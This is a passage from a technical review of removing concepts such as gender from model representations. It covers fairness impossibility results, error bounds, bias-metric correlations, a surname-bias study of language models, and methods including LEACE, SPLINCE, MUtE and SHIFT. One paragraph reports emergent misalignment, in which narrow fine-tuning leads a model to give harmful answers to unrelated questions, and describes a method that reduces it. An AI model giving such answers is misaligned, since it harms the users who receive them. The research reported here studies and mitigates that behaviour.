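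This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because whether vectors carry information about gender depends on which people they represent as well as on how the model encodes them. An edit that makes the vectors independent of gender in one population may not do so in another.

In the paper's bank example, the designer of the representation has data on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, but a local branch receives 80 loan applications from the first group and 37 from the second. Parity at the branch depends only on those 117 people. The change in the groups' relative sizes doesn't break parity by itself, because parity compares acceptance rates. If the applicants were random samples of their groups, a rule that accepts half of each group in the designer's data would accept about half of each at the branch. Parity can fail if the branch attracts applicants who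 aren't typical of their group. Suppose the rule favours people with a steady salary, and a nearby hospital employs many members of the first group. The rule might then accept 60 of the 80 applicants from that group (75%) and 12 of the 37 from the other (32%).

Papers with positive results avoid the problem because they measure fairness on a population the designer has access to. Zemel and colleagues, for example, built and tested their prototypes on the same census records. The impossibility proof uses a population chosen to be as bad as possible, and smaller changes in the population do limited harm. Suppose a rule's selection rates differ between groups by at most 5 percentage points in the designer's data, and each group's distribution of vectors then shifts by a total variation distance of at most 0.1. Each group's selection rate can change by at most 10 points, so the new gap is at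 most 25 points, which is still a weak guarantee for a bank that promised its customers a gap of 5.

The paper proves a limit for equalized odds that applies even if the population stays the same. Suppose two customers receive the same cleaned vectors, one to find surgeons and the other to find Spanish speakers, and the vectors allow both to do so without error. If women and men differ in how often they are surgeons or how often they speak Spanish, the vectors can't guarantee equalized odds on both tasks for every classifier.

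To see why, consider a malicious customer who uses the surgeon classifier to select "Spanish speakers". Equalized odds would require surgeons to be equally common among the women and men who speak Spanish, and also among the women and men who don't. A second malicious customer might use the Spanish classifier to select "surgeons". Spanish speakers would then have to be equally common among female and male surgeons, and among women and men in other professions. Together, these requirements fix the proportions of people who are both, only one, or neither. The proportions would have to be the same for women as for men, which contradicts the assumption that the groups differ. (The argument doesn't apply if one task is simply the reverse of the other.)

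A designer could avoid this by keeping only the answer to the surgeon question, but then the vectors would be useless for anything else. The theorem is less worrying for honest customers, because it assumes that perfect accuracy is possible on both tasks, and a customer who achieves it automatically satisfies equalized odds.

The same paper also gives a reason not to judge features one at a time. It proves that deleting a feature can make the most accurate classifier's error rates more equal or less equal across groups, depending on which other features remain. This can happen even if the deleted feature is uncorrelated with both the group and the outcome.

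### What equal selection rates cost in accuracy

When removal achieves demographic parity, some decisions must be wrong if the groups differ in how often the outcome is positive. Zhao and Gordon (2019) calculate the minimum number of errors in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*.

Call the share of each group with a positive outcome its base rate, $p_0$ in one group and $p_1$ in the other. Under demographic parity, a classifier selects the same share $q$ of both groups. Every mistake changes the number of people selected by one, compared with a perfect classifier. So the error rate in a group is at least the distance between its base rate and $q$. Adding up the two groups gives

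$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\ge\; |p_0 - q| + |q - p_1| \;\ge\; |p_0 - p_1|.$$

The last step holds because going from $p_0$ to $p_1$ by way of $q$ can't be shorter than going directly.

Suppose that 60% of the men and 30% of the women who apply are qualified. The error rates for the two groups must then add up to at least 30%, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. The employer's choice of $q$ determines how the errors are divided between men and women.

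| Share selected in each group | Minimum error rate, men | Minimum error rate, women | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 45% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

If the employer selects 45% of each group, it rejects at least 15 qualified men for every 100 men who apply and accepts at least 15 unqualified women for every 100 women who apply. Overall accuracy can hide such errors. If men make up 90% of the applicants and the employer selects 60% of each group, the overall error rate can be as low as 3%, even though 30% of the women receive the wrong decision.

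The bound applies to every method that achieves demographic parity, including the separate thresholds that Lipton and colleagues prefer, so it isn't an argument for thresholds over removal. The bound is weaker if parity is only approximate. With a gap of 10 points between the selection rates, the two error rates must sum to at least 0.2. LEACE can reduce accuracy by less than the bound requires because it doesn't equalise selection rates.

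How much these errors matter depends on where the labels come from. If "qualified" means that a manager rated someone highly, and the manager underrated women, some decisions that the formula counts as errors would correct the manager's mistakes. If the label instead records whether a patient has a disease, the errors are missed diagnoses and needless treatments.

Zhao and Gordon also prove that a fair representation helps bring the two groups' error rates close together when the best decision rules for the groups are similar. In the example of the engineers and the finance students, the best rules are opposites, so this result does not guarantee similar error rates.

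### Bias in word vectors and bias in decisions

Many researchers who try to reduce bias measure only intrinsic bias, which is bias in the representation or in the model's associations, and assume that extrinsic bias, which is bias in decisions, will fall with it. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, found that about a third of the papers on gender bias they reviewed reported only intrinsic measures. They give the example of a system that filters CVs. A true-positive-rate gap in favour of men means that the system rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, but it is unclear how applicants are affected when male names lie closer to career words in the vector space.

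Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption on vectors for single words. Their intrinsic measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a word $w$, it starts from

$$s(w) = \text{average similarity to male words} - \text{average similarity to female words},$$

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It then compares two sets of words, such as career words and family words. The result is positive if career words lean more towards the male words than family words do.

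They trained vectors with two common algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and made many versions with more or less bias. To change the bias, they either deleted stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the training text or moved pairs of words such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. For each version, they trained a system that used the vectors and measured how its precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of the system's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positives that it finds. One system worked out which person a pronoun refers to, and the others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

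Across hundreds of systems, no correlation held in general. For pronouns, systems built on word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but those built on fastText showed none. For recall on English hate speech, the correlation was positive when the vectors had been changed directly and negative when the training text had been changed. A developer who saw WEAT improve therefore could not tell whether the system had become fairer.

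Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left out methods that delete a gender direction because, given Gonen and Goldberg's findings, they expected such methods to improve WEAT scores without changing decisions. Their experiment is therefore evidence about WEAT, and only indirectly about concept removal.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the correlations were missing because the two measures concerned different stereotypes. One of the standard WEAT word lists is about mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test is about occupations. A typical sentence in that test is "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Katô and Miyao repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the vectors in each setting, and computed WEAT with words from the pronoun test.

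| Test of the system | Correlation with WEAT, standard word lists | Correlation with WEAT, words from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns and occupations | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matching words, WEAT predicted bias well in the pronoun system but still predicted little about bias in the hate speech system. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because the pronoun task directly links an occupation to "he" or "she", which is close to what WEAT measures. A hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hate speech, so the hate speech system's decision depends on much more than the association between two words.

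Even for pronouns, the system still scored about 0.1 higher in F1 on stereotypical sentences than on the others when WEAT was zero. A strong correlation therefore makes WEAT useful for ranking vectors, but not for showing that a system is fair.

These experiments used older word vectors, which give each word the same representation in every sentence, but the distinction also applies to later language models. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that a model's associations can be independent of how fairly it performs, and that this should not be surprising.

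### Chilean surnames in eight language models

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, August 2026) tested the link in current models using Chilean surnames. Some surnames in Chile are closely tied to social class, and families with elite surnames are concentrated in a few neighbourhoods of Santiago. The study used 10 elite surnames, 10 common ones and 10 rare ones. It included the rare surnames to check whether the models were responding to class or just to unusual names.

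Abdullah X measured association by giving each model only a surname and asking it to divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige, and likewise for secondary school. To measure decisions, Abdullah X had the models score invented candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing the name on each profile but keeping the evidence identical. The table shows the average difference between elite and common surnames.

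| Model | Association, in points out of 100 | Decision, in score points | Decision, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
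| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Gemini had the strongest association but almost no difference in its decisions. Llama had one of the weakest associations, yet it was the only model whose decisions favoured elite surnames by a statistically detectable amount, which was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201, with a p-value of 0.633. Across 80 data points comparing individual pairs of surnames within models, the correlation was 0.065.

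All eight models gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, so the associations were not just a reaction to unusual names. When the models could decline to guess, Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from no other surnames, while four models always declined. Neither behavior was accompanied by biased decisions.

Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, as Abdullah X acknowledges. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decisions also hardly varied with the surname, so there was little variation for an association to predict. The study showed that the surname's effect on decisions was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction for five models, but could not show this for GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano or Llama.

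The candidates were invented, and in the main test the prompts told the models how to weigh the evidence. Those instructions probably limited the influence of stereotypes, although there was no clear elite advantage without them either. Karvonen and Marks found that racial and gender gaps in hiring could appear once prompts included realistic details about the employer, so a test with such details might give a different result for surnames too. Abdullah X had also planned to repeat the prompts, try them in English and change one model's provider, but cancelled these checks because the project had exceeded its $6.75 budget.

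The study measured what the models wrote, not their internal vectors, so it doesn't test whether removing social class from a representation would change decisions. It does weaken a common reason for removing it, because a strong association in a model's answers was not a sign of biased decisions. Most of these models showed almost no bias in these decisions, so erasing the association would have had little bias to correct.

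### Choosing a measure of the decisions

Researchers who measure decisions directly must still choose which measure to use, because different measures of the same classifier can give conflicting results. Orgad and Belinkov trained one profession classifier on the biographies and tested it on the original test data and on two balanced versions. They deleted biographies in one version and repeated them in the other until each profession had as many women as men.

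The total true-positive-rate gap over all professions was nearly the same each time, at 2.35, 2.38 and 2.41, but the pattern of precision gaps reversed. On the original data, the correlation between a profession's precision gap and its share of women was 0.71, which suggests that the classifier's positive predictions were more reliable for women in mostly female professions. On the balanced data, the correlation was −0.89 with deletion and −0.80 with repetition, which suggests that positive predictions were less reliable for women in those professions.

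Precision depends on how common a profession is in each group. A classifier might recognise 80% of nurses and wrongly label 5% of other people as nurses, whatever their gender. If the test data contain 90 female nurses, 10 male nurses and 100 other people of each gender, 72 of the 77 women it labels as nurses are nurses, compared with 8 of the 13 men. Its precision is 94% for women and 62% for men, although it satisfies equalized odds. With equal numbers of female and male nurses, this difference would disappear. A classifier that too readily labels women as nurses would then have lower precision for women, which probably explains why the correlation changed sign.

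The true-positive-rate gap was stable, which is reassuring because the LEACE experiment used that measure. But Orgad and Belinkov also measured how strongly predictions depend on gender among people with the same profession. This second measure fell from 2.27 to 0.23 when they balanced the test data by repeating biographies, although the classifier was unchanged. A removal method tested on balanced data could therefore appear to have eliminated a bias that the same measure would still show on the original data.

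## Whether the two goals call for the same removal

Even if an edit works perfectly, fairness and interpretability can require opposite treatment of proxies, the features that correlate with the unwanted concept. An employer that wants equal selection rates has to remove everything that differs on average between women and men, including skill if it differs. A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses gender has to keep skill, because removing it could change the output even if the model doesn't use gender.

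### Two applicants with the same skill

Among the four applicants in the LEACE example, one woman and one man each have a skill of 2. The table compares LEACE with an edit that only sets the gender signal to zero.

| Applicant | Skill | Gender signal | Skill after LEACE | Skill after deleting only the gender signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Woman | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Man | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
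| Man | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

LEACE gives both groups the scores 1 and 3, so any cutoff selects equal shares of women and men. But the woman with a skill of 2 now scores two points less than the man with the same skill. Deleting only the gender signal gives these two people the same score but leaves the women's average at 3 and the men's at 1.

LEACE therefore suits an employer that aims for demographic parity. Deleting only the signal suits Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people deserve similar treatment, if similarity means similar skill. It also suits equalized odds if skill determines who is qualified. If the job requires a skill of at least 2, both women and one man qualify, and a cutoff at 2 selects exactly those three. After LEACE, the qualified woman with a skill of 2 has the same score as the unqualified man, so no cutoff can separate them.

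Whether LEACE makes the scores fairer depends on why they differ. If the skill test overrates every woman by one point and underrates every man by one point, LEACE happens to restore the true scores, while the narrower edit preserves the test's bias. If the test is accurate, LEACE lowers a woman's score because other women are skilled. The vectors are the same in both cases, so no removal method can detect whether the test is biased.

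The narrower edit, which deletes only the gender signal, is better for testing what a model uses. If a model scores applicants on skill alone, deleting the gender signal changes none of its scores, which correctly indicates that it ignores gender. LEACE changes every score by one point, which a researcher could easily mistake for reliance on gender. If a model instead adds half the gender signal to the skill score, deleting the signal moves each score by 0.5, the amount gender contributed, while LEACE moves each score by 1.5.

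Researchers can still use LEACE to test how well a model performs once a linear probe can no longer find the concept or anything that gives it away. A large drop in performance is ambiguous because the loss of information about skill or some other correlate may have caused it. A very small drop is more informative because the edit affected the correlates too. After Kim and colleagues used LEACE to remove sex from their X-ray vectors, the retrained diagnostic classifiers performed almost as well as before. This is better evidence that the classifiers can do without linear information about sex than the same result from a narrower edit would have been.

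If the groups had the same average skill, LEACE would make the narrower edit. Otherwise, a researcher can find that edit by comparing people with equal skill. The woman and the man with a skill of 2 differ by (0, 2), which is purely the gender signal. With real vectors, the paired texts that Kumar and colleagues suggest could serve the same purpose, though somebody has to decide what may differ within a pair.

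### Proxies that the model converts into the concept

A narrow edit can still reduce the influence of some proxies. Karvonen and Marks's edit, for example, weakened the preference for graduates of historically Black colleges, probably because the models' decisions had partly depended on the race they inferred from the college. Such an edit leaves in place any effect the college has apart from race. An employer that objects only to decisions based on race might stop there, but one that wants equal selection rates would also have to address that effect.

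Broader suppression also affects untargeted attributes that correlate with the target. *BiasFlow* (2026) reports a test on celebrity photographs in which an image network learned to recognise blond hair while a penalty discouraged it from relying on gender. Linear probes were then used to read 12 attributes from the network's vectors, ranging from narrow eyes, which had almost no correlation with gender in the labels, to gender itself. Without the penalty, an attribute's correlation with gender had little to do with how accurately a probe could read it, with rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.12. With the penalty, the rank correlations were between −0.80 and −0.26, so attributes more closely tied to gender tended to be harder to read. Some attributes may simply be harder to recognise than others, and *BiasFlow* notes that two attributes with uncorrelated labels can still share features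 inside the network.

Removing features correlated with gender, along with gender itself, helps achieve demographic parity, but it confounds a test of whether the network uses gender to recognise blond hair.

### Protecting the task with SPLINCE

Some methods try to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect a concept while preserving the information the task needs. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) called existing removal methods "overzealous" because they also delete desirable features, which hurts performance and leads to wrong interpretations. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) took this work further in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, which introduced a method called SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version).

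SPLINCE adds a second condition to LEACE. Let $g_c$ be the list of covariances between each coordinate of the representation and the concept, and $g_y$ the corresponding list for the task label. The edit is a matrix $P$, applied after subtracting the overall mean, that satisfies

$$P g_c = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P g_y = g_y.$$

The left condition, which LEACE also imposes, stops linear probes from finding the concept. The right condition preserves the covariance between the representation and the label. SPLINCE uses the edit that meets both conditions while moving the vectors least. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) puts LEACE and SPLINCE in a common framework and notes that preserving only the length of $g_y$ would be a weaker requirement. An edit could then keep the overall strength of the connection with the task but change its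 direction.

For the four applicants, $g_c$ is (1, 1). If the task is to predict skill, $g_y$ is (2, 1). Only one matrix sends (1, 1) to zero and leaves (2, 1) where it is:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying SPLINCE and adding back the overall mean gives both groups the vectors (0, −1) and (4, 1). The woman with a skill of 2 now scores 0 and the man with the same skill scores 4, so the gap between them is twice as large as after LEACE. Originally, half of the variance in skill came from the difference between the groups and half from differences within them. Both methods delete the half that came from the difference between groups, but SPLINCE also doubles the differences within groups to restore the lost covariance.

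This case is extreme because SPLINCE has no freedom in two dimensions. The effect is milder for the six surgeons and nurses from the discussion of nullspace projection. LEACE lowered the surgeons' average profession score from 1 to 0.89, while SPLINCE keeps it at 1. But all three surgeons started at 1, and SPLINCE moves the woman to 1.5 and the men to 0.83 and 0.67. SPLINCE preserves the strength of the task signal across the population, but it can change individual people's positions.

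The advantage also depends on whether and how the classifier is retrained after the edit. LEACE and SPLINCE delete the same direction, so they leave a linear classifier the same information, and a classifier refitted without restrictions makes the same predictions after either edit. For the four applicants, the best linear prediction of skill is 1 for one member of each group and 3 for the other in both cases. The two edits can give different results if the last layer stays frozen, as it often does in a language model, or if training penalises large weights. This is because SPLINCE leaves the task signal larger, so the classifier can use it with smaller weights.

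Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on benchmarks including the biographies and WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether models match pronouns to occupations by stereotype. It removed the protected attribute while preserving more information about the main task. This makes it useful to a company that needs linear guardedness and can't retrain its model. However, SPLINCE does not settle the conflict over equally skilled applicants, and it makes that conflict worse for the four applicants.

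### Pairing each removal with a counterfactual

Auditors often want to swap a person's gender instead of deleting it. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) showed that an ideal removal already contains such a swap.

Perfect removal must give women and men the same distribution of edited vectors. To preserve as much information as possible, it must also be reversible within each group, so that anyone who knew a person's gender could recover the original vector. Such an edit therefore consists of two reversible maps, $f_w$ for women and $f_m$ for men, that lead to the same distribution. To find the man who corresponds to a woman with vector $x$, one applies the women's map and then runs the men's map backwards:

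$$x_{\text{counterfactual}} = f_m^{-1}(f_w(x)).$$

Infinitely many pairs of maps satisfy these conditions, which don't require matched people to be alike. MUtE narrows the choice by assuming that a change of gender mostly shifts a vector along the line between the groups' centres. It rotates the space and then, one coordinate at a time, replaces each value according to its rank within the person's group. For example, a woman at the 70th percentile of women on a coordinate gets the same new value as a man at the 70th percentile of men. MUtE repeats this with new rotations until the groups match. For a new vector, a classifier predicts the person's gender to choose the map, so a misclassified person's vector goes through the wrong one.

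Saillenfest tested the edited vectors on the biographies, with gender as the concept, and on tweets, with race as the concept. The table includes KRaM, an older nonlinear method, for comparison. Smaller gaps are better.

| Data and vectors | Task accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, unedited | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| Biographies, KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
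| Biographies, MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| Tweets, unedited | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| Tweets, KRaM | 73.1% | 0.084 | 0.006 |
| Tweets, MUtE | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

MUtE preserved far more task performance than KRaM on the biographies and still nearly halved the true-positive-rate gap, but KRaM was better on all three measures on the tweets. New nonlinear probes did no better on MUtE's vectors than guessing the majority class, yet a sizeable parity gap remained for the biographies. Complete removal would have closed that gap, by the data-processing inequality, so the vectors probably still contain some information about gender that the probes did not detect.

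The counterfactuals can also serve as training data, so no one's vector has to be edited when the classifier is in use. Saillenfest trained classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and their counterfactuals. On the biographies, the true-positive-rate gap fell from 0.171 to 0.105 and accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. On the tweets, the gap fell from 0.155 to 0.109 and accuracy hardly changed. The version that produced these figures doesn't need gender and profession labels for the same people, which should help companies that keep demographic and hiring records separately.

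Whether these are the right counterparts again depends on how one treats proxies. MUtE matches people by rank, so it would pair the woman with a skill of 2 with the man with a skill of 0, and the woman with a skill of 4 with the man with a skill of 2. A model that scores people on skill alone would then score each woman two points above her counterpart, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that it favours women. Someone alleging discrimination would instead compare the woman and the man who both have a skill of 2. Pairing by rank suits an employer that regards the whole difference in skill as an effect of unequal treatment and wants a classifier to disregard it.

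Texts decoded from the counterfactual vectors show a similar problem. Saillenfest swapped the gender in the vectors of 628 short biographies and decoded them back into text. With MUtE, 85% of the gendered words matched the new gender, compared with 46% for adding the difference between the group means, but the rest of the text also changed more. One biography described a man who had studied at Mercyhurst College in Pennsylvania and taken a doctorate at the University of South Carolina. In the decoded version, a woman had studied at a Mercyhurst College in South Carolina and taken her doctorate at an invented university in Pennsylvania. The decoder makes some mistakes by itself, but it stayed much closer to the wording when it decoded the vectors of texts in which only the gendered words had been swapped. In an audit, a change in the score could therefore come from the university as easily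 as from the gender.

MUtE handles only one attribute at a time, and Saillenfest warns that erasing that attribute may lead a model to rely on unprotected proxies and to treat people who belong to several disadvantaged groups worse.

### Let a person judge the features

All these methods start with labels for the unwanted concept and use a formula to determine what to remove. Another approach starts with interpretability. A researcher looks at the features a model has learned and removes those they judge irrelevant to the task, without needing to know in advance what the unwanted concept is.

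The main difficulty is that a single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a vector as a sum of more interpretable parts:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. $b$ is the same for every input, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part of the representation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active for any input. Ideally, one feature is active for female pronouns, for example, and another for hospitals. Removing a feature means setting its $f_i(x)$ to zero.

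In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features in a procedure they call SHIFT and tested it on the biographies. To make the problem as hard as possible, they trained a profession classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so that gender and profession coincided exactly and the labels did not indicate which one the classifier was meant to learn. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

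Neither LEACE nor SPLINCE could solve this with the training labels alone. LEACE would make the mean representations of the male professors and the female nurses equal, which would remove the linear difference between the professions along with gender. In SPLINCE, $g_c$ and $g_y$ would be the same vector, which the edit would have to both delete and preserve.

The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and the autoencoders had 64 features for each number in the model's vectors. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy and found 67 that mattered. For each, they read the passages of ordinary text that activated it most and checked which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and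 set those 55 to zero. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, and 50% means no relation.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, classifier retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
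| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mainly detecting gender. After SHIFT and retraining on the same one-sided data, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. The human choices worked at least as well as an automatic selection that used the balanced labels. Marks and colleagues tried the same procedure with neurons, but they could interpret almost none of them and gave up. Even removing neurons chosen with the balanced labels was much less effective.

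*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter, which can pick up rarer concepts, and improved profession accuracy by a further 1.7%.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues identify directions for unwanted concepts inside a language model and project them out while the model trains on new data, so that it can't learn to use them for the new task. One of their three tests was on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Without any change to the training data, their method cut the number of such answers to about a tenth and did not lower performance on the training task.

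SHIFT resembles the narrower edit for the four applicants, because it keeps any feature that a person considers relevant, however strongly it correlates with gender. This is a disadvantage for demographic parity, but the balanced test could not reveal it, because a perfect profession classifier selects both genders equally often when there are as many male nurses as female ones. In the full collection of biographies, where most surgeons are men, the same classifier would select more men as surgeons, and SHIFT would not prevent this.

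### Features that mix concepts

Removing a feature affects every concept that the feature encodes. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of these units appeared on all four lists. In a sparse autoencoder with some 16,000 features, about 18% still did. Larger autoencoders had less overlap but did not eliminate it.

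They then compared ways of suppressing a concept. SHIFT sets a feature to zero whenever it is active. Fereidouni and colleagues propose weakening it according to how typical its current activity is of the target concept:

$$\tilde a = (1 - \pi(a))\, a,$$

where $a$ is the activity and $\pi(a)$ is the probability that activity of this size comes from the target concept, if all concepts are equally common. Suppose a feature has an activity of 3, a level four times as common for nouns as for verbs, and these are the only two concepts. To suppress nouns, the method sets $\pi(a)$ to 0.8 and reduces the activity to 0.6. At a level more typical of verbs, it would leave most of the activity in place.

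They scored each method by subtracting its average loss of accuracy on the other concepts from its loss on the target concept. They made the same comparison for the model's confidence. On the autoencoders' features, setting units to zero was the worst of five methods in 36 of 40 comparisons. For parts of speech, it scored zero on accuracy because it harmed the other categories as much as the target. The gentler method worked better on autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. For news topics, for example, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.60 with one of the larger autoencoders.

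So autoencoders separate concepts better than neurons do, but zeroing their features loses part of that advantage. The finding doesn't transfer directly to SHIFT, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose units by how active they were, while Marks and colleagues chose features that influenced the classifier and then inspected each one. Fereidouni and colleagues also tested grammatical categories, topics and emotions, not gender or race.

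The features an autoencoder learns may also depend on chance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders for image models from different random starting points and paired the features that pointed in the most similar directions. Li removed each feature of a pair in turn and compared the changes in the model's output. The two changes were nearly the same for 12% to 70% of the pairs, depending on the model and the size of the autoencoder. So someone who approves removing a feature might have approved an edit with a different effect if the autoencoder had started from a different point. Removing many features together may be more stable than removing one, but Li's comparison of single pairs doesn't test this.

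A feature's label can also be misleading. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) uses a toy model whose true features are known, and points out that a learned feature can have exactly the right direction but never become active when the thing it stands for is present. Setting such a feature to zero changes nothing, so the paper recommends removing each feature and checking that the intended output falls while the others do not change.

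Even a well-chosen feature may have little influence alone. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing one feature across a whole image lowered the classifier's raw score for the correct aircraft by only 0.098 on average, though this was more than suppressing a random feature did. The evidence for each aircraft was spread over many features and places in the image. SHIFT likewise had to remove 55 features at once, so someone has to judge many features before the edit makes much difference.

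Better training may reduce these problems. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for autoencoders. On Pythia-160M, the training method in *Aligned Training* (2026) consistently beats the standard one on a version of that benchmark. A high score means that removing the features for gender, for example, helps a classifier recognise professions.

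### Errors of judgement and respectable proxies

The person who inspects the features can also be wrong. Marks and colleagues built the training data themselves, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal, and features for female pronouns are easy to recognise. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for may miss subtler features. The features also leave out part of the vector, which nobody can inspect. In Pythia-70M, this reconstruction error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

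Having a machine make the judgement saves labour but doesn't test whether the judgement is good. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model to decide which features were interpretable and irrelevant. Scores with and without this step had a correlation of 0.81, so the step made fairly little difference to comparisons between autoencoders. However, the model was given only features already selected for their connection with the unwanted signal, and a person inspecting features in a real case might have to make that selection unaided.

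Proxies that look legitimate are harder still. Suppose a classifier for loans has a feature that responds to long, unbroken employment. An inspector would probably keep it, since steady work is a sensible reason to expect repayment. But women take more career breaks to look after children, so the feature also lowers women's scores. Reading the passages that activate it wouldn't reveal this, because they are about employment. The lender would have to compare approval rates for women and men to find out, and then decide whether steady work predicts repayment well enough to justify the difference.
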